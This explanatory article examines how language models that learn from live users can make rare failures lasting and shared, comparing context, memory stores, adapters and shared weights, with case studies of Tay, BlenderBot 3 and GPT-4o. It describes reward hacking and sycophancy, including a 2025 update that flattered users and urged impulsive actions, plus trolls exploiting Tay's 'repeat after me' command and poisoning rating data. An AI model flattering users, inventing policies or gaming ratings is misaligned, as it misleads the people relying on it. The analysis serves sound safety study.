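# AI systems that learn from live user interactions, and whether rare misbehavior becomes permanent and shared

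## Where a deployed model can keep what it learns

Large language models are programs that generate text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, coding tools, and much customer service. Most stop learning before the public uses them. Some systems keep learning from their users, and researchers want more to do so through continual learning, which includes any method that lets a model keep learning over time without being retrained from scratch. Current proposals even include models that change their own internal numbers while they work. A coding assistant that learned from a correction would not need the same correction again and again. But such a system could also retain mistakes, and where it stores them determines how long they last and which other users they affect.

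A model's internal numbers are called weights. NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications policy, defines them as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. Developers set the weights by running the model on enormous amounts of text and adjusting them so that it better predicts the next piece. They then train it further to make it a usable assistant. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights, and an instance is one running copy of the model. A company with millions of customers runs many instances at once, and they normally all load the same checkpoint, so they share the same weights.

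Beyond its weights, an instance has only its context, the text it receives for one conversation or task. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software feeds the start back in. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes its main programming interface as stateless: a developer's program sends the full conversation every time. (An optional feature, still in beta, keeps the conversation on Anthropic's side and deletes it within an hour of its last use.)

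The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle of a model in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing a model means no longer changing its weights, so users get the same model that testers evaluated, and it does not learn while they use it. The developer may still train a successor on user feedback, but tests the successor before anyone uses it.

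### Failures that need no plan

Misbehavior means any output or action that the people responsible for a system would reject if they saw and understood it. This includes carelessness, such as a false statement delivered with confidence, and reward hacking, where a model scores well in training without doing what the score was meant to measure, for instance by flattering the person rating it. A model with a hidden aim of its own would also count, but a failure can become permanent and widespread without such an aim.

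The Oxford group's essay describes how a model could become less safe without being attacked. Users sometimes push back when a model refuses a request, and many of them have honest reasons. If the model updates toward whatever satisfies users, it learns that pushback usually comes from legitimate people, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on AI agents that keep learning, makes a comparison with human jobs, where people rewarded for billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time. Both are arguments about what could happen, and neither includes measurements.

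In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a support assistant that handles 50,000 conversations a day. Once in 100,000 conversations, on average, the assistant makes up a refund rule, telling a customer that the shop takes back opened goods for 90 days when it takes back only unopened ones.

If the weights never change and the system keeps no memory, the failure occurs about once every two days, or some 180 times a year. Each time, it misleads one customer and may cost the shop money. The tendency is permanent and every instance has it, because it comes from the shared weights. But this setup rules out feedback, in which one occurrence makes the next more likely.

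### Keeping text: the context and the memory store

The false rule stays in the conversation's context, and every later reply takes it as input. If the customer asks how to send the headphones back, the assistant will probably build on what it has already written. The effect ends with the session and is limited to one customer. Anyone with the transcript can read the false rule.

With a memory store, the system saves text or records outside the model and puts them back into the context in later sessions. Who shares an entry and how long it lasts depend on the store's design. GitHub, the code-hosting company, has a memory store in public preview for its Copilot coding assistant. Copilot saves a user's preferences for that user's sessions only, and facts about a repository (a shared project folder) for everyone who has Copilot's memory feature for that repository. Copilot creates repository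 facts only from the activity of people with write access. Each fact cites the code that supports it, and Copilot checks these citations against the current code before relying on the fact. Entries that go unused for 28 days are deleted, though successful use can restart that period. Repository owners can read and delete the facts.

Deleting a stored fact may not remove everything the system learned from it, and some controls that appear to delete facts leave them in place. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, a guide to the company's code editor, deleting a repository fact removes it for everyone, but asking the assistant to forget an entry only votes it down. GitHub's *Copilot memory has more controls for deletion scope and the copilot cli* (2026) announced a repository-level off switch that stops the reading and writing of facts but does not delete existing ones.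 In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on AI agents with lasting memory and found that 27 offered any way to roll back. They observe that deletion in such systems often removes one copy of a record but leaves the summaries the system had already made from it.

If the assistant saves the refund rule in one customer's notes, that customer gets the same wrong answer next month. If it saves the rule in a store shared by all customers, the note comes up whenever anyone asks about opened goods. If one conversation in a hundred is about opened goods, a failure that used to happen every other day now happens up to 500 times a day, even though the model's weights haven't changed. An expiry date wouldn't help if each use reset it, because the note is used constantly. Checking the note against the shop's written policy, similar to how GitHub uses citations,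 would stop the error. Otherwise, an employee can find and delete the note and any summaries that repeat it.

### How a reward signal changes weights

Writing experience into weights is a different operation, because it leaves no sentence behind. For a given question, the weights assign a probability to every possible answer. A training step takes an answer the model actually gave, works out for each weight whether a slight increase or decrease would make that answer more probable, and then moves all the weights a tiny distance together. The reward signal, a number that scores the answer, sets the direction and the size of the move. In its simplest form the rule is:

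change in weights = η × (r − b) × ∇ log p(answer | question)

Here p is the probability the model gave to its answer, and ∇ log p is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction to change the weights to raise that probability. r is the reward, b is the average reward for comparable answers, and η is a small step size. Working systems add refinements but use the same logic.

The formula doesn't account for whether the rule the model states is real. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1, a thumbs-down is worth 0, and the average is 0.6. A customer who hears about the invented 90-day refund is delighted and taps thumbs-up. That rating is 0.4 above average, so the step makes the invented rule more probable. Another customer hears the true rule, is disappointed, and taps thumbs-down. That rating is 0.6 below average, so the step makes the true rule less probable.

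The same weights also produce the assistant's answers about warranties, exchanges and delivery fees, so a training step that favors generous refund rules may also change those answers in ways that are hard to predict. Some methods use no reward and raise the probability of whatever a text contains, which is equivalent to setting (r − b) to 1. These methods reinforce false sentences in the text as strongly as true ones.

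### Keeping weights: one session, one user, everyone

A system can learn this way and still discard what it learned at the end of the session. The developer freezes the main weights and lets the system adjust a small extra set for the task at hand. Ding and colleagues describe one such method, TMEM, which trains lessons from a running task into LoRA weights (a compact add-on that modifies a frozen model), so the agent need not carry its whole history in the context. According to their survey, this design keeps a bad update within the add-on.

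The shop's assistant could therefore keep applying the refund rule after the sentence stating it had dropped out of the context, and nothing in the current text would explain why. Nobody could read the rule from the temporary weights, but nobody would need to, because the system discards them all an hour later.

An add-on that the system keeps for the customer's next visit becomes an adapter, or personal weights. Not every adapter is a memory, because developers usually train a LoRA adapter once and then leave it fixed. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, counts adapters as memory when they durably store information about a task or a user. Its test is whether a method specifies how to write to the adapter, combine it with others, retrieve from it and roll it back. The regular customer with a personal adapter might get the false rule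 for months, worded differently each time. The shop can delete the adapter, but that also deletes what it stored about the customer's sizes, preferences and past complaints.

Shared weights are the main weights that serve everybody. Once the shop trains the refund conversation into them and loads the result into its instances, any customer can use the rule, even one who never had a similar conversation. The rule can last until later training happens to undo it or the company rolls back to an earlier checkpoint. Rolling back also discards everything useful the model has learned since that checkpoint.

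A single thumbs-up would barely change a large model. The worry is that a thumbs-up for a failure makes it slightly more probable, so it comes up more often, collects more thumbs-ups, and becomes more probable again. Whether this loop develops depends partly on how often the failure occurs to begin with.

Shared weights are the hardest place to make precise repairs. The Oxford group notes that a harmful document can be deleted, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. It adds that the model's training to refuse dangerous requests is stored in those same weights, with no partition to protect it from later updates.

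### Lifetime and reach

The example involves two measures, lifetime (how long a bad output can keep affecting behavior) and reach (how many users it can affect).

| Where the refund rule ends up | Lifetime | Reach | Can a person read it? | Can a person delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context of one session | Until the session ends | One customer | Yes | Yes, by ending the session |
| Memory store | Until deletion or expiry | One customer, or all who share the store | Yes, if it holds text | Yes, entry by entry, if no copies remain |
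| Temporary weights for one session | Until the session ends | One customer | No | Yes, by discarding the whole set |
| Personal weights or adapter | Until someone replaces or deletes them | One customer | No | Only together with the rest of the adapter |
| Shared weights | Until later training or a rollback removes it | Every customer | No | No reliable way to remove it alone |

Whether a model stores what it learns in weights or memory doesn't determine how risky that learning is, though people often treat weights as dangerous and memory as harmless. A memory store shared by a whole customer base can affect all of those customers without changing the weights, while weights updated for a single session change the model but may be discarded within an hour.

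Readability also varies separately. Han and colleagues rate memory outside the weights strongest on records of origin, permissions and deletion, and memory inside them weakest on auditing and deletion. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes similar distinctions (bounded or unbounded updates, legible or inscrutable ones, individual or shared memories) and treats each as a matter of degree. It judges the risks to be much worse when updates are both inscrutable and unbounded, so that the model can drift arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined. It also acknowledges a drawback of text, which is that an agent that keeps everything it has learned in ordinary files can copy them easily, and bad habits could spread to new agents along with the files. Even so, readable text seems better for anyone who has to find the refund rule and remove it.

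Online learning on shared weights is the extreme case because what the model learns lasts longest, spreads most widely, and is stored in the form people are least able to read.

### Online learning and batch learning from deployment

User data can get into shared weights in two ways. In online learning, the weights update on data from users while the model is in use. In batch learning from deployment, the developer collects user data for a time, trains a new checkpoint on it, and then releases that checkpoint. The old one serves customers until then. IBM's *What is continual learning?* makes a related distinction between training on a stream of data seen only once and offline training that goes over a fixed dataset several times. For a rare failure, the pause before release matters more than the number of passes over the data.

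Both routes change the same weights, so batch learning can make the refund rule last just as long and mislead just as many customers. But it also leaves time to check the data before training and the new checkpoint before release. The shop has 350,000 conversations a week, of which three or four contain the invented rule. Someone could filter those out, if anyone noticed them. A test of the new checkpoint on 10,000 ordinary conversations has only about a one in ten chance of showing a failure that occurs once in 100,000. But if a week's training had raised the rate to one in 100, so that nearly every question about opened goods got the false answer, the same test would show about a hundred cases.

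Online learning removes or at least shrinks that opportunity. The weights keep changing, so test results start to go out of date with the next update. In practice, the line between online and batch learning is blurry, since a developer who trains and releases a new checkpoint every few hours is doing batch learning with very small batches. Shorter cycles leave less time to find a few bad conversations among the rest.

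## Microsoft's Tay, 2016

The standard example of a machine that picked up bad behavior from the public is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on March 23, 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Many of the worst tweets involved no learning, and Microsoft never publicly explained whether anything inside Tay changed while it was online. The public evidence therefore does not establish that Tay was an early case of a few users' input changing the behavior that every user meets, as the usual story of trolls teaching it to hate implies.

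### What Microsoft built

Microsoft's research division and its Bing team made Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, in the voice of a 19-year-old woman. It ran on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* quoted the project's About page, where Microsoft named anonymized public data as Tay's main source and claimed to have modeled, cleaned and filtered it. Before any member of the public wrote to it, Tay also had material written by staff, including improvisational comedians.

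Tay also kept information about individuals. If people shared personal details, it tracked their nickname, gender, favorite food, ZIP code and relationship status, according to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*. Users could delete this profile, though Microsoft could keep anonymized conversations for up to a year. This personal memory is the only kind of learning from users that the company described in any detail. Its slogan was that Tay got smarter the more you chatted with it. Kati London, the researcher who led the project, told BuzzFeed News that this meant more appropriate and more relevant replies. When the reporter asked how Tay did this, she said it was part of the "special sauce."

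In Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that the team had put in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. He gave no figures and did not describe the stress tests. From outside the company, Russell Cameron Thomas, a blogger with experience in software development, noticed a special rule for Gamergate, an online controversy over sexism in video games (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016). But Ingram reported in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016) that Microsoft apparently had no automatic block on racist labels or common swear words. The filters seem to have covered little beyond the subjects that staff expected to cause trouble.

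### One day on Twitter

Thomas reconstructed the day from tweets and from posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board where users of the politics section like to provoke mainstream targets. The first thread about Tay appeared there at 11:00 a.m. For nearly six hours, users sent the bot abuse more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked, and Thomas concluded that this abuse did not corrupt Tay. At about 4:50 p.m. one user stumbled on a command that made Tay post whatever the user wrote after the words "repeat after me." Five minutes later another user posted instructions and a demonstration on the board.

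From then on, anyone could make Microsoft's Tay account publish any sentence. Trolls shared the tweets as screenshots, which could leave out the requests that had produced them.

TechRepublic reported that Tay gained more than 50,000 followers and posted nearly 100,000 tweets in under 24 hours, while The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) put the number of tweets at more than 96,000. Tay ran for about 16 hours, averaging roughly 100 tweets a minute. Shortly after midnight it signed off with a tweet about humans needing sleep. That morning Microsoft staff began deleting the most offensive messages.

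Microsoft gave three explanations in two days, and only the first attributed the offensive replies to learning. On March 24 it told reporters that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," and that these reflected the kinds of interactions some people were having with it. A spokesperson also blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (eWeek, *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). On March 25 Lee apologized, blaming "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had exploited a vulnerability. He took full responsibility for a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not elaborate on what the oversight was (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

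On March 30 Tay came back online. It tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Those tweets mentioned Tay's own username, so they filled the feeds of its more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again, made the account private, and explained that staff had accidentally put it online during testing. Tay never returned, and Microsoft released a successor called Zo in December.

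The cannabis tweets more likely came from Tay's original material than from the attack. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016) showed Tay joking about marijuana on launch day, before 4chan's users found the repeat command. The bot's brief return doesn't show whether Tay had retained anything the trolls wrote.

### Repeating a user's words

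News coverage used the word "learned" for several different operations. The simplest is an echo, in which the program copies the user's words into its reply. It doesn't need to store anything, and Tay is unchanged for the next user. In the terms used for the online shop's refund rule, the bad output stays in the context of one conversation.

In the "repeat after me" tweets, Tay copied what a user had written. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest were such copies. Thousands of people could read each one on Twitter, which made the failures look more widespread. But a tweet's audience does not affect what the bot posts to other users, so each failure was limited to Tay's exchange with one user.

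Thomas at first wrote that the repeated text entered Tay's language system, where later conversations could reuse and remix it, and that the trolls reinforced it the more they talked. Later the same day he withdrew this on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space. He had looked for planted text in later tweets and found none, and it now appeared to him that Tay repeated the words only when someone gave the command. He searched alone and for a short time, so his search can't rule out reuse.

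Thomas also argued that an engineer had written the command as a rule, probably for use during development, because it was too blunt for a system that learned to chat. He found similar commands in the files of Alice, a chatbot from the 1990s. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018), a history of chatbots by Microsoft staff, describes Alice as a system of scripts that users could customize. Thomas's finding suggests that the feature was familiar in older chatbots, but it does not prove that Tay used the same code.

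### Giving one user's words to another

A chatbot can also save phrases from one user and use them, whole or in pieces, in replies to others. A slur saved in this shared memory can reach thousands of people until somebody deletes it.

Several engineers and researchers assumed that Tay worked this way. A post on the blog Ftrain at the time described it as copying bits of input into a database of stock phrases, rearranging them, and later parroting them to other people. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, gave a similar account in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016). He thought "learning" was a poor word for recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words. Neither Hammond nor the Ftrain post cited access to Tay's code.

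The best candidate for reuse among the tweets is a pair that Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, shows side by side. A user tweeted at Tay that Jews "prolly" did 9/11, adding that this seemed likely though they didn't really know. Tay soon tweeted the claim as fact, without the hedge, so it wasn't a literal copy. To show reuse, one would need to know that Tay's tweet went to a different person, that nobody had asked for it with the repeat command, and that the phrase was not in Tay's original data. The last condition is hard to meet because Tay's data came from the public web, where this conspiracy theory had been for years.

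The same difficulty affects the tweet that reporters most often cited as proof that Tay was learning from the abuse. A user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." Nobody had asked it to repeat that. Thomas read the sentence as typical output from a program that draws on a large body of text, with Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism linked in the data and Gervais put in the wrong place. The BuzzFeed reporter's experience gives this reading some support. The reporter, who had access to Tay for a week before the public did, asked whether it would kill baby Hitler and got the reply "Of course." A comedian may have written that line, but either way Tay could already reply to a question about Hitler before the trolls arrived.

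Other tweets contradicted each other. Within 15 hours, Tay called feminism a cult and a cancer and also said it loved feminism. When users tweeted "Bruce Jenner" at it, its replies ranged from praising Caitlyn Jenner as a hero to mocking her as not a real woman, and The Verge found that users had not asked Tay to repeat either phrase. A program that picks from a stock of kind and cruel sentences would behave like this, as would a statistical model that chooses at random among likely replies. The contradictions are evidence against the idea that the trolls taught Tay a consistent set of views, but they don't show when the cruel sentences entered the system.

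### Changing the weights

The strongest form of learning would have been online learning on shared weights. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, a 2017 course post, comes close to describing this when it says Tay used people's responses to refine its conversational model. IEEE Spectrum's 2019 retrospective, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, goes further, claiming that Tay internalized some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted.

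None of the tweets above needs this explanation. To test it, somebody could have asked Tay the same harmless questions all day and counted the hostile answers. A rising share would have meant that something carried over from one user to the next, but it wouldn't have shown whether Tay's weights had changed or its store of phrases had grown. Microsoft's engineers could have determined which from their records, but the company never published them, and it deleted many of the tweets that outsiders would need.

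The best evidence that users taught Tay anything is therefore the statement of March 24, since its writers presumably had access to the people who built the system. But "as it learns" is vague, and the later phrases about commenting skills and a vulnerability fit a forgotten command at least as well as they fit learning from users. Even the launch publicity is unclear about who was supposed to do the learning. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that Microsoft would be evolving the experience based on what it saw as people chatted, which could mean that engineers would read transcripts and release improved versions. Lee wrote in the apology that his team expected to learn more from increased interaction and that the AI would get better and better. Tay's own software may have learned very little on the day beyond facts about particular users.

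Thomas accepted that persistent trolling can corrupt a chatbot. He quoted a developer whose own bot had turned casually racist a day or two after activation. The developer traced the change through the logs to one particularly vitriolic user. Instead of wiping the bot, the developer left it running to see whether it would recover, and some months later it was much less racist but still made a racist remark from time to time. The account is a single anonymous forum comment with no details of the bot's design, but it links one person's words to the bot's later behavior, which the public evidence on Tay does not. It also suggests that ordinary conversation can dilute a troll's influence without removing it.

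### XiaoIce, the forerunner that kept its own conversations

Lee presented Tay as a follow-up to XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in May 2014. He wrote that some 40 million people were using XiaoIce, and that its success made the team wonder whether a similar AI would captivate people in a radically different culture. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that by 2018 XiaoIce had reached more than 660 million users in five countries, under several names.

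Microsoft has published how XiaoIce produces its replies, which it did not do for Tay. Its engineers stored the bot's exchanges with users, which came to more than 30 billion pairs of message and reply by May 2018. The system searches these for messages similar to the user's. About 70% of its replies come from its own earlier conversations, so most of what a user reads has already been sent to someone else.

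XiaoIce's store of conversation pairs can spread a failure, as the shop's shared notes can. If XiaoIce makes an unpleasant remark and the system stores it, anyone who later writes a similar message may get the same remark, and that new exchange can be stored too. To prevent this, Microsoft uses a filter that keeps only pairs suited to the character it designed, a reliable and affectionate 18-year-old girl. The filter has to be very good, because if one pair in a million were bad and got through, a store of 30 billion pairs would hold 30,000 bad ones.

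The team measured success by the number of conversation turns in a session, which averaged 23. Zhou and colleagues saw that a bot could inflate this number with replies like "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which bore people in the long run. So they averaged over periods of one to six months, long enough for bored users to leave. This deals with one form of reward hacking, but it doesn't help with replies that users enjoy and everyone else would find hateful, because a lonely teenager and a troll who keeps coming back can produce the same number of turns.

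XiaoIce had no scandal on Tay's scale. The journalist Vanian suggested this was because XiaoIce learned its language from China's heavily censored web, where local watchdogs would probably shut down anyone who tried to provoke it, while Tay was on Twitter, which had far looser controls. His inference is plausible. If he was right, Microsoft could learn little from XiaoIce's two quiet years in China about how such a bot would do among users who wanted it to fail.

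Tay may have used the same method as XiaoIce, which finds replies more than it composes them. A commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages and to have quit Microsoft over its direction, insisted that Tay was "a search engine" and not AI. Tay's reversals on feminism would also fit, since Shum and colleagues list inconsistent personality as XiaoIce's main technical weakness. But nobody has verified the commenter's identity, and Microsoft has not confirmed the resemblance. Two years after Tay, Shum and colleagues at Microsoft still wrote that a social chatbot needs to learn continuously from its interactions with users.

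### Learning or foresight

Early coverage mostly blamed the public. BBC's *Tay* summed up Microsoft's apology as a claim that Tay's views came from nurture, not nature. Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) blamed the public more directly in its headline, but described it as nearly impossible to determine exactly what had gone wrong.

Others blame Microsoft for failing to anticipate and prevent the takeover, and Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* mentions a debate about this failure. A precedent from the year before should have helped Microsoft. As Ingram recalled, Coca-Cola had launched a bot that only retweeted messages from fans, and the news company Gawker got it to retweet passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*.

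Azeem Azhar, an AI expert whom Ingram quoted, thought Microsoft could have blocked a list of terms, narrowed the range of replies, or had people moderate Tay for the first few days, even if that made it slower. Moderation would have taken about 17 people working without a break, at 100 tweets a minute and ten seconds a tweet. A list of blocked words would have been much cheaper and would have stopped many of the echoes, though not the Gervais tweet, which contains no slur.

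Hammond considered fixes like these sensible but superficial, because Tay would still not have understood what it was posting. He wanted a program with just enough knowledge to detect when someone was gaming it. He also suggested that Tay name its source whenever it used a newly learned "fact" in a public tweet, expecting that the embarrassment would deter most bullies. Attribution would also have shown which tweets came from which users, something outsiders still can't determine. GitHub does something similar with Copilot by attaching a citation to every stored fact.

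Lee said the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse and missed one. Thomas suspected instead that developers had left a rule in the product that nobody checked for, an ordinary quality control failure that could be caught without understanding trolls. He admitted that he had no access to the code or the test results.

Lee wrote in the apology that nobody can fully predict how people will misuse an AI system without learning from mistakes, and that doing AI right means iterating with many people, often in public. This is a fair point about a system that changes with every conversation, because no test before launch can include what strangers will later tell it. But if Thomas is right, the repeat command was already in the software when testing ended, and freezing Tay's weights would not have disabled it.

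## Learning from public ratings in batches: BlenderBot 3 and GPT-4o

In August 2022, six years after Tay, Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public website, to improve the chatbot through conversations with strangers. Its developers cited Tay as an example of what hostile users can do, and they kept a delay between what users typed and what the model learned. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the bot in its subtitle as one that "continually" learns, but a footnote explains that the model trains in successive large batches and does not update online. Because of this batch learning from deployment, abuse could not reach other users through the weights on the day it arrived.

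### How Meta collected the ratings

Meta built the largest BlenderBot 3, which had 175 billion weights, by training its earlier language model OPT-175B further on dialogue. The bot could search the internet, and it saved short notes about the person it was talking to, such as "I have a black cat," in a memory that the person could read. The notes took effect immediately, but the weights did not change until the next round of training.

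Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons (off topic, nonsensical, rude, spam or other), after which the bot apologized and sometimes asked what it could have done better. A list of forbidden words and a separate classifier (a model that sorts text, here into safe and unsafe) checked each reply before it appeared. If either flagged the reply, the bot changed the subject.

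In a first trial with the public, users marked 0.16% of the largest model's 9,197 messages as rude or inappropriate, which is about 15 messages. Paid reviewers judged 31% of the users' own messages to be bad, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, so a bot that learned by imitating its users would have had many rude messages to copy.

### Telling helpers from trolls

Ratings can mislead training too, because a troll can mark a vile message as fine. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) ran a small test of how much damage this does. They trained a classifier to separate safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages labeled by simulated users, about ten per user. The classifier got 4% of new messages wrong when all the users were honest, and 31% wrong when half were trolls who flipped 80% of their labels. Deleting exactly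 the mislabeled messages, which is possible only in a simulation, reduced the error to 8%.

To guess which labels were false, the researchers divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and had it predict the labels in the remaining part. They treated a user's label as suspect if it disagreed with the prediction. Deleting only the suspect labels cut the error to 19%. Because trolls tend to mislabel repeatedly, the researchers also tried removing every user whose labels disagreed too often, then deleting the remaining suspect labels. This cut the error to 12%.

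A gentler version blends the two kinds of evidence into one score:

score(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × g(the same user's other messages)

f(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose, g is the average of f over the user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and f(x) is 0.4. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.65. If they average 0.2, it is 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.5, the system keeps the label from the first user and discards the same label from the second. This method reached 15% error and did no harm when there were no trolls, while the harsher methods discarded some honest labels in that case and raised the error from 4% to 5% or 6%.

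None of the filters worked against "gaslight trolls", Ju and colleagues' term for users who write only subtly nasty messages and mark all of them safe. The error was 21% without any filter and rose to 38% when whole users were deleted. The researchers suspect that the model couldn't recognize the false labels because the data contained no messages of that kind with correct labels. They consider such trolls realistic. In the BlenderBot 3 data, people did not label their own messages, so a nasty message counted as safe by default.

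All these filters assume that honest people's labels agree with the model's predictions. That is reasonable for slurs but would be a poor assumption for the online shop's invented refund rule. Honest customers like that rule, so a customer who kept objecting to it would look like a troll.

### What BlenderBot 3x gained

Meta collected conversations from August 5 to November 17, 2022 and trained a successor on them. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analyzed 227,637 conversations from that period. They classed about a quarter as adversarial, meaning that the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages in the conversation. Reviewers found 0.6% of the bot's replies inappropriate in ordinary conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones.

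The users' ratings were only moderately informative. Reviewers approved of 90% of the replies that users had liked, compared with 82.5% of those left unrated. They approved of 46% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate and 53% of those flagged as nonsensical. Trolls may have caused only a few of these disagreements, since the ratings in adversarial conversations were not dramatically worse than the rest.

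Most replies had no rating, so the team trained a reward model to predict whether people would call a reply good or bad, and used it to label the unrated ones. Trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, the model matched the reviewers' unanimous verdicts 80.7% of the time. Filtering out unreliable users raised that to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 reviewer labels instead gave 88.8%, and combining both sources gave 89.2%. The test treated the reviewers' verdicts as correct, which favors a model trained on their labels. Even so, using labels from paid reviewers improved accuracy far more than filtering out unreliable users did.

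To save computing, the team first tested training methods on a small version with 3 billion weights. Training it to imitate what users had written made it worse. When the team trained it to make replies the reward model had labeled good more likely and those labeled bad less likely, the share of its replies that the reward model approved rose from 83% to 90%.

But the improved model was no safer. In the most hostile conversations, a safety classifier rated 59.8% of its replies safe, compared with 64.2% before training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to score many qualities besides safety, and that it marked some unsafe replies as good.

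They repaired this with new training examples that paired each conversation that had led to an unsafe reply with a polite refusal to continue on that subject. When they used the same refusal every time, the model gave it in harmless conversations too, and the reward model's approval dropped to 40%. Refusals that named the subject worked better, and so did training the model not to refuse in safe conversations. The resulting model gave safe replies 99.6% of the time in the hostile conversations, with no loss of general quality.

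The team then trained the 175-billion-weight model in three rounds, taking the good examples only from users who had written nothing unsafe. Reviewers rated each version's replies on a sample of 213 conversations.

| Version | Good | Inappropriate | Off topic | Nonsensical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| After round 1 | 88.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| After round 2 | 90.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
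| After round 3 (BlenderBot 3x) | 94.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Overall quality improved a lot. The drop in inappropriate replies is less certain, because it amounts to a handful of replies in a sample of this size, and the team sampled only conversations that were safe up to that point. Members of the public liked 3.47% of the new model's messages, up from 2.12%. They flagged fewer as inappropriate and slightly more as nonsensical.

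BlenderBot 3x is a fairly encouraging case for the question of rare failures. Training on strangers' conversations changed its shared weights, and about a quarter of those conversations were hostile, yet the bot apparently became less offensive. This depended on paid reviewers, a safety classifier trained on more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and several months in which no user talked to a partly trained model.

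### GPT-4o in April 2025

Meta's researchers had worried about people who rate in bad faith, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran into trouble with sincere ratings. ChatGPT ran on a model called GPT-4o at the time, and OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, OpenAI did new training and ran tests before replacing the version in use.

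OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the training combines several reward signals, and that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the outcome. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

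A made-up example shows how training can come to favor flattery without anyone intending it. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings average 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the thumbs ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63, so training favors honesty. At 40%, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favors flattery. The preference flips once the thumbs ratings count for more than a third, and just below that point, a small change elsewhere in the mixture would be enough to flip it. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave its signals.

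The updated model was sycophantic: it sought the user's approval at the expense of honest or useful answers. OpenAI reported that, besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode also describes the model endorsing harmful ideas.

#### The tests before release

OpenAI had run the update through offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their behavior with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new model.

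This kind of A/B test measures thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers, and how much people use the product. The new reward signal had trained the model to get thumbs-up ratings, so the test partly measured, on other users, what training had just increased. A model that got those ratings through flattery would pass.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, in what it calls vibe checks, and some thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company weighed their impressions against the positive numbers, launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

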